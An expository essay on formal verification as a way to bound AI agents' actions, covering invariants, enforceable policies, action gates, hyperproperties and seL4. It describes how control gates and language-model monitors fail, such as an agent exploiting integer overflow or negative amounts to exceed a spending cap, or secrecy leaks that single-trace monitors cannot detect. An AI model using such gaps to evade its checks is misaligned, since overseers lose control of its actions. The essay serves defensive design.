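# Proving what an AI system will never do without predicting what it will do

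## The difference between forecasting actions and ruling them out

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves what a program can and cannot do. Its practitioners describe every step the program could take, then show mathematically that no sequence of those steps leads to a forbidden event. The method developed in the 1960s and 1970s, partly for programs with too many possible runs to test. It is particularly attractive for AI systems because people want assurances about systems that outperform them, but usually cannot predict what such a system will do next. A proof that covers every available action does not require anyone to predict which one the system will choose.

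In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the computer averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that match. Its builders, who wrote the paper, could not have written down its moves beforehand. They could still know that it would never move a bishop like a rook or leave its own king open to capture, because they knew how it produced moves.

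*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the circuit. Each of the 480 chess chips contained an array of 64 cells, one per square, and each cell held a four-bit record of the piece standing there. Signals spread from a cell only along the lines on which its piece may move, so the array generated moves that followed each piece's way of moving. It could still generate a move that exposed the mover's own king, which the rules forbid. After trying a move, the chip therefore ran a separate test of whether the other side could now take the king and, if so, abandoned the position and went back. Software searched the beginning of each line of play and the chips searched only the end, so the guarantee for the whole machine needs the same rule in both places. The test did not depend on which moves the machine preferred. Between games of the 1997 match, the team changed how much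 weight Deep Blue gave each feature of a position, which altered how it played but not the set of moves it could play.

### Vinge's principle and its limits

Deep Blue's builders could not have predicted all its moves. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met the same problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, quotes Vinge's account, in which his editor's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A companion article, *Vinge's Principle*, states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could make those moves against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue. Nobody on the team could play that well, so none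 of them could predict every move.

The argument rules out predicting every move, but it is compatible with predicting many of them. Some moves are so much better than any alternative that a club player can predict them. Campbell and colleagues call such moves forced, and designed the search to follow long sequences of them. Yampolskiy (2019), who presents the principle as a formal impossibility result, accordingly restricts it to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently".

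A reader's comment under the Arbital article raises a better objection, that a person could calculate Deep Blue's exact move with pencil and paper because its program is a finite list of instructions. That is true, and it shows that the principle is about resources. Hsu puts the 1997 machine's search at close to 40 billion positions per move. At one position a second, without sleep, a person would need more than twelve hundred years to work out the first move. The Arbital article allows for this by claiming only that someone "without machine aid" can't predict the move. Even a second copy of the machine, though, would predict moves only for the positions someone gave it.

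The principle also does not hold in simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play. For example, in endings with a king and one pawn against a lone king, Deep Blue's chip looked up in a stored table whether the side with the pawn wins. No intelligence can improve on a correct entry in that table.

Someone who cannot predict an agent's moves can still be quite confident about the result. Most people would have bet on Deep Blue against a beginner without being able to name one of its moves. Arbital's term for this combination of confidence and ignorance is Vingean uncertainty. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger in a strange city cannot say which way the friend driving will turn at the next junction, but fully expects to arrive at the airport.

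Confidence about the result of a game rests on a belief about what the machine is aiming at and how competently it pursues that aim. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player named RandomBlue. Someone assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position. If there are 20 legal moves, a person with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose could honestly give each 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast of the result is completely different. An unexpected move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, while the same move by RandomBlue suggests that it will soon lose.

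Such beliefs can be wrong in a single position. In Foo's (2014) radio feature *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, recalls that a bug made the machine play a dreadful but legal random move near the end of the first game in 1997. In the second game, Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn. Campbell and Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard disagree about whether the random move had unsettled him, but both think he believed the machine was too strong to have left him a draw.

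Knowing that Deep Blue will make only legal moves is different from either forecast, because it rules out actions whichever moves the machine rates highest and however well it plays. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives another example. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program will not reach out and knock the board over. A proof about an unpredictable system can provide this kind of knowledge.

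### States, traces and invariants

The proofs use a few terms, which *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) illustrates with a toy program. The program has two variables, x and y, which both start at 1. It repeats one step forever, simultaneously changing x to x + y + 2 and y to y + 2.

A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects what can happen next. Here it is a pair of values, such as x = 4, y = 3. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run, such as (1, 1), (4, 3), (9, 5), (16, 7), (25, 9), .... If only the actions matter, a trace may list those instead. An *invariant* is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. This trace suggests that x is always a perfect square, but the five states shown don't prove that this holds for later ones.

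To prove it, Lamport uses induction. The statement must be true at the start, and if it is true in any state, it must still be true after the next step. A statement that meets both conditions is an *inductive invariant*. "x is a perfect square" is not one, because it is true when x = 4 and y = 4, and one step later x is 10. The program never reaches x = 4, y = 4, but the statement alone does not exclude that state.

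The remedy is to prove the stronger statement that y is an odd positive number and x = ((y + 1)/2)². Let k = (y + 1)/2. Then x = k² and y + 2 = 2k + 1, so the step turns x into k² + 2k + 1, which is (k + 1)². The step also adds 2 to y, which keeps y odd and raises k by one, so the statement is still true after the step. It was true at the start, with k = 1, and it implies that x is a perfect square. As Lamport notes, every invariant follows from some inductive invariant, and learning to write a usable one comes only with practice.

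*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) analyzes a program that, unlike that one, can run in more than one way. A producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. Either may act next, in an order that nobody can predict, but the number of messages, n, must stay between 0 and b. If the producer checks for room and inserts its message in a single step, this follows immediately by induction. The producer adds a message only when n is below b, and the consumer removes one only when n is above 0, so every step keeps n within its limits.

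In Lamport's version, the check and the insertion are separate steps, so 0 ≤ n ≤ b is no longer inductive by itself. It allows a state in which the buffer is full and the producer has finished its check and is about to insert. The proof also needs the condition that the buffer has room whenever the producer has passed its check but not yet inserted.

### Safety and liveness

The same 1977 paper introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the producer inserting a message into a full buffer. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the consumer receiving every message. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a property as the set of infinite traces, or runs, that satisfy it, and extends a run that stops by repeating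 its last state forever.

- P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β that satisfies P. In symbols, ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A violation of a liveness property has no such point, because however long a message has waited, the consumer might still take it next.

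Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a program that must compute the right answer must never stop with a wrong one (safety) and must eventually stop (liveness). A safety proof uses invariants, while a liveness proof typically needs a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever.

As Lamport points out, a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, just as a chess computer that never moves makes no illegal moves. A safety proof therefore may not show that a system does anything. Adding a deadline partly fixes this. No finite run can refute "the system eventually answers", but "the system answers within ten seconds" fails at a definite moment, so it counts as a safety property if the state includes a clock. However, a component that can only block actions cannot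 make a slow system answer in time.

### "For every action"

An AI system can enter an invariance proof in the same way as the buffer's unpredictable schedule, or as a human user. Lamport models a user's input as a choice that the description of the program leaves open. Any permitted value may arrive, and the proof has to cover all of them. The same treatment suits a system that is too capable to predict. Let I be the set of states in which the statement is true, A(s) the set of actions available in state s, and T(s, a) the set of states that may follow when the system takes action a there. The induction step then reads:

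∀s ∈ I, ∀a ∈ A(s), ∀s′ ∈ T(s, a): s′ ∈ I

The formula means that from any state where the statement is true, every available action leads only to states where it is still true. The letter a appears only under the quantifier "for every action" and never stands for the particular action that the AI will take. The formula has no term for the system's goals, training or reasoning. A forecast would need such a term, say π(s) for the action that the system's policy π selects in state s, and Vinge's principle implies that a weaker predictor cannot work out π(s) for every state. Arbital likewise concludes that when an agent must approve the design of its own successor, the successor's actions should occur only inside quantifiers.

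A result in this form is robust to changes in how the system chooses its actions. Deep Blue and a RandomBlue restricted to legal moves play very differently, but "every move is legal" is true of both, and would be true of a Deep Blue that was trying to lose. However, the statement must also hold for actions the system would never take. A good driver does not steer off a bridge, yet "the car stays on the bridge" is false if A(s) includes every possible turn of the wheel. To make it true, someone has to change T by putting up a railing, or shrink A(s) by installing a component that blocks the dangerous turns, as the legality test blocked illegal moves on the chip.

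The guarantee can fail even when the logic is correct, because A, T or the description of the state may not match the system. If the system gains an action outside A(s), or an action has an effect outside T(s, a), the proof is still valid but no longer describes the system. In Lamport's example, an implementation of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor will not give the right answer if the operating system can alter its variables at will. Similarly, Deep Blue's legality test read the four-bit records in its cells. If one of those records had disagreed with the wooden board, the test could have passed a move that was illegal in the actual game.

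Few of the things people ask of a safe AI system are stated as precisely as the rules of chess. "Never send money without approval" refers to an event that would appear in a log, but "never manipulate the user" does not until somebody defines manipulation as a specific event. An average error rate below one per cent describes many runs together, not any single run. How much of what people want from safe AI fits the form "for every action, never this"? And what must stay fixed for such a statement to remain true, when the system may learn, meet conditions that nobody modelled, or rewrite itself?

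## Stating the prohibition so that it can be enforced

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives three prohibitions for an assistant that can send email and transfer money: it must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user revokes access. A user might well add a fourth, that the assistant must never manipulate them. All four have the form "it must never do X", but a program can check only two of them as written.

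That program could be a *monitor*, which watches a run and reports violations, or a *gate*, which receives each proposed action before it takes effect and can block or replace it. Either needs a test that it can apply to the run so far. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety, the test is whether the run already contains a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning that violates the prohibition however the run continues. If the daily limit is $1,000, a transfer of $700 followed by one of $400 to the same person on the same day is a bad prefix, while the $700 transfer alone is not. A precise prohibition must specify which finite traces are bad prefixes.

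### What halting a run can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies a gate that either allows the next step or halts the run permanently, and shows that it can enforce only safety properties. The gate receives only one run, so whether that run satisfies the requirement cannot depend on other runs. It has no information about later steps, and the run might stop at any point, so it must reject a forbidden beginning even if later steps could make up for it. When the gate rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps, so the violation must occur at a definite point. Any requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

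Schneider describes such gates as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, a list of the steps it accepts and the state each one leads to. His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. This automaton has two states, so the gate needs only one bit of memory, however long the program runs. The automaton starts in the "no file read" state, which accepts every step. Reading a file moves it to the second state, which accepts every step except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton does not accept the step and the gate halts the program.

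The guarantee covers only what the definition of "send" includes. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition must include them all. For the email assistant, a calendar invitation or the reference line on a payment could also carry text to another person. The program must also be unable to alter the automaton, or it could reset the state to "no file read".

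Schneider's result implies that several gates in a row enforce all their requirements together, so the designer can give each prohibition its own small automaton. It also implies that enforcing a stricter requirement enforces the original one. The designer can therefore use a stricter requirement when the original is hard to check, although the gate may then block harmless actions.

### Holding actions back

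A gate that can do more than halt a run can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved this for *edit automata*, which can suppress an action and insert it again later. One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. This rule has no bad prefixes, because the audit could still come later. An edit automaton suppresses the program's actions, lets the program carry on as if they had happened, and releases them all once the program reaches the audit. If the audit never comes, none of the actions take effect, and a run with no actions obeys the rule.

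The method works for every computable requirement that permits the empty run and has what the paper calls the infinite renewal property, which means that an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. The automaton can release what it has held back whenever the run so far complies. "Every file that the program opens, it eventually closes" lacks this property if there are several files. A program could always open the next file before closing the previous one, so that it eventually closes every file but never reaches a moment when all of them are closed.

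Edit automata rely on pretending that an action has happened, which fails when the action has to reach the outside world to have its effect. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. A reply comes only if someone receives the email, and by then nobody can unsend it. Much of what an assistant does with email and money has this problem.

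### Actions that a gate can only observe

There are even some safety properties that a gate cannot enforce, such as deadlines. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program does not enforce this rule, because time keeps passing. If the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, stopping the program would enforce it.

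Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the gate can prevent, and *observable* ones, which it can only register, such as a tick of the clock. They then compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in until more than three ticks have passed.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three ticks.

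The login rule and the delivery rule are both safety properties. The gate can block a login that would violate the login rule. But the delivery rule is violated when the fourth tick arrives without a delivery, and the gate cannot block a tick. One tick earlier, the run still complied and a delivery could have prevented the violation, so the gate had nothing to block.

Basin and colleagues proved that a gate can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every violating trace must contain a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action, a program must be able to decide whether a given finite trace can still turn out compliant, and the empty trace must comply. The result assumes that the gate can only permit an action or stop the system. An enforcer that can also issue commands could meet the delivery deadline by ordering the delivery, provided it has the means to deliver. EnfGuard,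 a tool built by Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025), can issue commands at any time, without waiting for the system to act.

### What a gate can enforce before an action commits

Ray's gates are meant for agents whose actions are irreversible, and they must decide on each action before it commits. A gate must be *sound*, meaning that the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be *complete*, or "transparent" in this literature, meaning that if the agent's proposals comply, the gate lets every one of them through unchanged and without delay. An edit automaton may hold compliant actions back, because it only has to deliver them eventually.

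The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. For any requirement that at least one trace satisfies, a sound and complete gate exists if and only if the requirement is a safety property and a program with access to those answers can decide, for every finite trace, whether it contains a bad prefix. Ray also proves a version for gates that are automata of a particular type, in which an automaton of the same type must be able to recognize the traces without bad prefixes.

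Half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate keeps track of the actions that have taken effect and blocks a proposed action exactly when that action would complete a bad prefix. Blocking leaves the trace unchanged, so it cannot cause a violation, and the agent can go on to propose something else.

For the other half, suppose that the requirement is not a safety property. Then some forbidden infinite trace has no bad prefix, so each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of some permitted trace. Let the agent propose the actions of the forbidden trace one by one. At every step, the gate has the same information as it would have on a permitted trace, so a complete gate must allow the action. The forbidden trace therefore happens. Ray shows that letting the gate decide at random or substitute one action for another does not help here.

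Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A complete gate must let the payment through because the confirmation may still come, but if it never does, the money is already gone. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, which doesn't work if the recipient confirms only after receiving the money. Sometimes the designer can reverse the order and require a confirmation before every payment, which is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

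### Checking the rules themselves

Anyone who writes many rules will want to know whether each one can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proved that no program can answer this for every rule if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. For each program, Ray constructed a rule that has a bad prefix exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether programs halt. A gate could still enforce such a rule one action at a time, but the rule's author has no reliable way to find out beforehand whether it can ever block anything.

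Ray also describes a more limited language for which a program can always answer the question. Its counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and the total for one recipient never affects the rule for another. If the limit is $1,000, all totals above $1,000 are equivalent, because none of them can fall back below it. The checker therefore has finitely many cases to consider. It also needs to examine only one recipient, because only payments to that recipient can break that recipient's limit. This puts the problem in PSPACE, meaning that the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, though the time may grow much faster. Spending caps, rate limits and revocation all fit this language, but a cap on spending minus refunds does not, because a refund would lower the total.

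Basin and colleagues found a similar boundary for a different question, whether a gate can enforce a given rule at all. A program can always answer that question for rules written as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. No program can always answer it if the automata also have a stack, an unlimited memory that returns the most recent item first. A rule might need a stack if it requires a system to undo all its actions, last one first, after a failure.

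### Sorting the assistant's four rules

Enforcing the spending cap requires a running total for each recipient and day. The gate adds the proposed amount to that total and blocks the transfer if the sum exceeds the cap. After a payment of $700, for example, it would block a transfer of $400 but allow one of $300. The gate also needs a trusted clock to determine the day.

The gate can enforce the revocation rule with only a flag, which it sets when the user revokes access. The rule is enforceable for the same reason as the ban on logging in after a failure, because the gate can block sending even though it cannot control what the user does.

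The rule "Never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list" is only partly checkable. Looking up the recipient is easy, but whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning. A phrase like "the surgeon who operated on the mayor" may identify someone without giving a name or number. The theorem would apply if a judge always decided this question correctly. In practice, the judge is fallible and is usually another language model, so Ray derives error rates for it instead of an absolute guarantee. A designer who insists on a proof can adopt the stricter rule that the assistant may email nobody outside the list. That rule is checkable and implies the original, but it also stops the assistant from emailing a new restaurant to book a table.

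There is no agreed question to ask a judge when enforcing "never manipulate the user". Two people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the assistant fairly warned the user or frightened them into a purchase. A designer can ban particular acts, such as stating that an offer ends today when the shop's database gives a later date, and a gate could enforce each ban. But the list would cover only the forms of manipulation that someone had thought of and managed to define. If manipulation means leading people to choose what they would not otherwise have chosen, the test also depends on what would have happened without the assistant's message, which the trace does not contain.

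### Secrecy compares several runs

Some exactly defined requirements also depend on more than one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. For example, a system's average response time over all runs might have to be at most one second. A single slow run does not violate this requirement by itself.

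Secrecy is also a hyperproperty. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, illustrate this with an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Neither offer is suspicious. Taken together, they show that the offer depends on the secret, so a colleague who knew the pattern could work out the secret from the offer. In simplified form, the requirement is that for any two traces t and t′ that begin with the same request:

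free(t) = free(t′) ⇒ offer(t) = offer(t′)

Every trace agrees with itself, so a single trace always satisfies this formula. A monitor that examines one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore never detect this kind of leak. The proof does not depend on how the monitor reaches its decisions, so a more intelligent monitor would do no better. Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge the assistant's actions one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked something in three trials, compared with one for a harmless version of the task. When the models received both runs side by side, eight detected the leak in every trial and one detected it in 17.

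A gate can even create a leak by blocking some of a system's runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. The output can be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If a gate blocks the runs in which the system picks a plain 0 or 1, the only output left is the secret. Removing runs can never violate a safety property, but here it violates secrecy.

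The usual remedy is to enforce a stricter requirement that is a safety property. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called FIDES, which labels each piece of data with a list of who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Anything in a language model's context might influence its output, so FIDES allows the output to be read only by people who may read everything in that context. Before an email is sent, the system checks that every recipient may read it. A single trace is enough to show a violation of this rule, so a gate can prevent it.

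The rule is conservative. If the model reads a confidential file and then writes a lunch invitation, the invitation inherits the file's label even if it contains nothing from the file. FIDES reduces this problem by storing confidential results in variables, which the model can pass between tools without reading them.

Labels still miss some leaks because they track data, not decisions. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about the data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues considered preventing this too, but concluded that it would essentially mean banning every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read anything secret. Such a ban is close to Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file, and would make most office assistants useless.

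In the calendar example, the assistant builds its offer from the free slots, which it is allowed to reveal, so tracking labelled data finds nothing wrong. Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect the leak: tolerate false alarms, test the assistant offline on many pairs of situations, or compare runs while it is in use. If the agent acts partly at random, any such comparison gives only statistical evidence. They also suggest preventing the leak by generating the offer from the free slots alone. The reason for a meeting then cannot affect the offer, though the assistant also loses any legitimate use of that information. Where the task allows it, prevention is better because it does not rely on detection.

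### Doing nothing

Lamport's point about idle programs applies to gates too. A gate that blocks every action enforces every safety property that concerns only the agent's own actions, except the one that no run can satisfy. A property that forbade doing nothing would also forbid every longer trace, because every trace starts before any action has been taken. In Schneider's example, a seller may do nothing except deliver once a customer has paid, so a seller who takes the money and then stops has not broken the rule.

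Completeness rules out a gate that blocks everything, but it does not ensure that the agent proposes anything useful. A designer who has proved that the assistant never overspends must still check separately whether it pays the bills. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the safety of individual actions, which most existing systems verify, from the safe completion of a task, and concludes that no current system reliably closes the gap between them at scale.

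## Proving the prohibition for every action the AI might choose

A gate is a program, and programmers make mistakes even in short programs. Before anyone relies on a spending cap, they need a proof that the gate's code enforces it for every sequence of transfers the AI might propose. Computer scientists developed the method for such proofs between 1949 and 1969, for programs unrelated to AI.

### From Turing to Hoare

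Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the method to a talk Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in June 1949. Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. Someone who has only the final total must check the whole sum at one sitting, because digits carry from one column to the next. If the sheet also gives the total of each column, they can check the columns separately. Similarly, a programmer can state what should be true of the computer's memory at various points in the program. The checker then only has to confirm that if one statement is true, the short stretch of instructions after it makes the next statement true.

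Turing's example was a program that computes n! (the product 1 × 2 × … × n) using only additions, with one loop inside another. A loop may repeat the same instructions millions of times, so nobody can check every repetition separately. Apt and Olderog (2019) note in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that Turing did not state invariants for the two loops.

In 1967, Robert Floyd published a method for proving statements about programs drawn as flowcharts. He attached statements to the arrows of the chart, with at least one inside each loop, and required a proof for every command that if the statement before it is true, the statement after it will be true too. If the first statement is true when the program starts, then by induction on the number of commands executed, each statement is true whenever the program reaches it, however often the loops repeat.

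In 1969, Tony Hoare adapted the method to programs written as text. In today's notation, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the program S runs, then Q is true when S finishes. Hoare's rule for loops is:

If {P ∧ B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B}.

In words, if one repetition of S preserves P, then any number of repetitions does, and when the loop stops, its condition B is false. P is the *loop invariant*. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0. While y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y·q. It is true at the start, because x = x + y·0, and each repetition moves one y from r to the product y·q. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder. If y is 0, the loop never stops, and the rule doesn't cover that case. In his talk,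 Turing had already suggested the usual way to prove that a loop finishes, which is to find a quantity that shrinks at every step.

### Treating the AI's output as arbitrary input

An assistant that handles payments may run indefinitely, so its prohibition must hold in every state, not only at the end. The proof therefore needs an inductive invariant that implies the prohibition. An invariant is inductive if it is true at the start and every step preserves it. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) calls these two conditions initiation and consecution. It also describes the *class invariant*, a similar condition that programmers use for an object such as a bank account. A new object satisfies the invariant, and every operation that outside code may call preserves it. The invariant therefore holds between calls, whichever operations outside code uses and in whatever order.

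An AI can take the place of that outside code. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the proof holds whatever the outside code returns. A variable *a* starts at 0, and a loop runs *m* times, with *j* counting the repetitions from 1. In each repetition, the program calls a function named "unknown" and either raises or lowers *a* by one, depending on the answer. The property to prove is that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. The invariant is −(*j* − 1) ≤ *a* ≤ *j* − 1, together with 1 ≤ *j* ≤ *m* + 1. Each repetition moves *a* by one and extends the permitted range by one in both directions, so *a* stays within the range whatever the answer was. When the loop ends, *j* is *m* + 1, so *a* is between −*m* and *m*.

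The function could choose its answer by tossing a coin or asking a language model, but the program accepts only two answers, and the proof covers both. An agent that names an amount of money has many more options, and the proof has to cover all of them.

### A spending cap that holds whatever the agent proposes

Suppose an agent may spend at most $100 a day, and its bank takes a few hours to settle each transfer. Let *spent* be the total settled today, *pending* the total of approved transfers not yet settled, and *v* the amount the agent proposes next. The prohibition is that *spent* must never exceed 100.

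A programmer might write a gate that approves a transfer whenever spent + v ≤ 100. Two transfers of $60 are enough to defeat it:

| Step | Spent | Pending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| The agent proposes 60, and the gate approves because 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | 0 | 60 |
| The agent proposes 60 again, and the gate approves because 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | 0 | 120 |
| The first transfer settles | 60 | 60 |
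| The second transfer settles | 120 | 0 |

The agent need not be malicious. It might simply repeat a payment because the first one has not shown up in the account.

The repaired gate also counts pending transfers, approving a transfer of v only when spent + pending + v ≤ 100. It refuses the second transfer because 0 + 60 + 60 = 120. But "spent ≤ 100" is still not inductive. It holds when spent and pending are both 60, but settling the pending transfer raises spent to 120. The induction fails because "spent ≤ 100" alone does not exclude that starting state, even though the repaired gate never lets the system reach it.

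As with Lamport's perfect squares, the solution is to prove something stronger: *spent + pending ≤ 100, and every amount is non-negative*. The gate must therefore also refuse any negative v. The proof checks the start and then each kind of step:

- **Start.** Nothing is spent or pending, and 0 + 0 ≤ 100.
- **Proposal.** If the gate refuses, nothing changes. If it approves, then v is non-negative and spent + pending + v ≤ 100. Pending rises by v, so the new sum is still at most 100.
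- **Settlement.** When a transfer of u settles, spent rises by u and pending falls by u, so the sum stays the same. Since u is non-negative, spent cannot become negative, and the other pending amounts do not change.
- **Midnight.** Spent returns to 0. It was not negative before, so the sum cannot rise.

Finally, the statement implies the prohibition. Pending is a sum of non-negative amounts, so spent is at most spent + pending, which is at most 100.

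The cap fails without the condition about negative amounts. Suppose the payment software accepts negative numbers and the gate does not refuse them. The agent proposes a transfer of −50, which the gate approves, so pending is −50. The agent then proposes 150. The gate computes 0 − 50 + 150 = 100 and approves that too. If the bank settles the larger transfer first, spent is 150. Spent + pending is still 100, but because pending is negative, this no longer implies that spent is at most 100.

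The cap holds whether the agent proposes amounts at random or has read the gate's code and searches for a sequence of transfers that would exceed it. It also holds for any order in which the bank settles the transfers.

The proof does depend on how the gate works. It assumes that the gate checks a proposal and updates pending in a single step. If these are separate steps, as in Lamport's buffer, two simultaneous proposals of $60 could both pass the check before the gate records either. The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic, which computers do not always follow. Leroy recounts that Hoare's 1969 paper distinguished three things a computer may do when a number exceeds the largest one it can store: halt, keep the largest number, or start again from 0. If a 32-bit machine starts again from 0, an agent with $60 pending could propose a transfer of $4,294,967,236. The sum is 2³², which the machine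 stores as 0, so the gate would approve the transfer. A proof about the actual program that modeled the machine's arithmetic at each step would have exposed this error.

### Rice's theorem

This proof concerned one short program. No checker can correctly determine for every program, including every AI, whether it will ever exceed the cap. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. He showed that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

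Suppose the checker for the spending cap existed. For any program H that cannot make payments, we could write a new program that runs H and transfers $200 if H finishes. The new program would exceed the cap exactly when H finishes, so the checker would reveal whether H finishes. Determining this is the halting problem, which is also behind Ray's result about rules. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

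The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be *sound* without being *complete*, which means that it never approves a program that violates the requirement but may reject some that comply. For example, a checker could approve a program only if the program's text contains no payment instruction outside the gate. This is easy to determine because it doesn't depend on the program's behaviour. The checker would reject a harmless program that pays a single $5 bill directly, but no program it approves could exceed the cap.

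Engineers can also choose which programs they have to verify. They may be unable to prove anything about an arbitrary program, but they can write a gate simple enough to verify. The AI can be arbitrarily complicated, because the proof holds for any output the AI sends to the gate. A gate that checks an agent's changes to itself can likewise reject every change that comes without a proof.

Sound verification rejects some harmless programs and leads developers to avoid some useful designs. Rice's theorem does not establish how much this must restrict the programs people need. The evidence on that comes from attempts to verify real software.

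### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and determines which parts of memory each program may use. If it works correctly, it can contain a program that nobody has analysed. seL4 is a small kernel built for this purpose. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, and report a machine-checked proof connecting the C code to an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. Their later article, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, discusses the design choices that made the kernel easier to verify.

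Programs on seL4 need a *capability* for everything they do. A capability is a record, held by the kernel, that specifies an object and what the holder may do with it. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved an upper limit on what a program can write. In the simpler terms of *Access Control Proof*, a guide to the proof files, nobody can modify data without an appropriate write capability for it. Sewell and colleagues also proved a limit on how a program's authority can change. Without this second limit, a program could acquire a new capability and then use it to write where it previously could not.

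The proof does not assume that the untrusted program behaves well. The program may run any instructions and make any requests to the kernel, and the proof shows that the capabilities it holds or can obtain limit the effects. Whoever sets up the system must therefore distribute the capabilities correctly. If they give an AI agent write access to its own audit log, the kernel will correctly allow the agent to rewrite the log.

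The proof assumes much more about the hardware. It assumes that the processor behaves as specified, and that the code that starts the machine, the handwritten assembler, and the handling of the caches that store recently used data are all correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that people have reviewed these parts thoroughly. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, which removes that assumption.

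Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A disk controller, for example, could overwrite data that no program has a capability to change. According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel cannot prevent this in general. The owner of each system must install hardware that restricts such devices, trust the devices and their drivers, or keep programs away from them.

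A proof for one processor does not automatically apply to another. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026, when it proved that programs cannot learn information without authorization. In June, it had proved the correctness of a version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, but only on RISC-V, a different family of processors.

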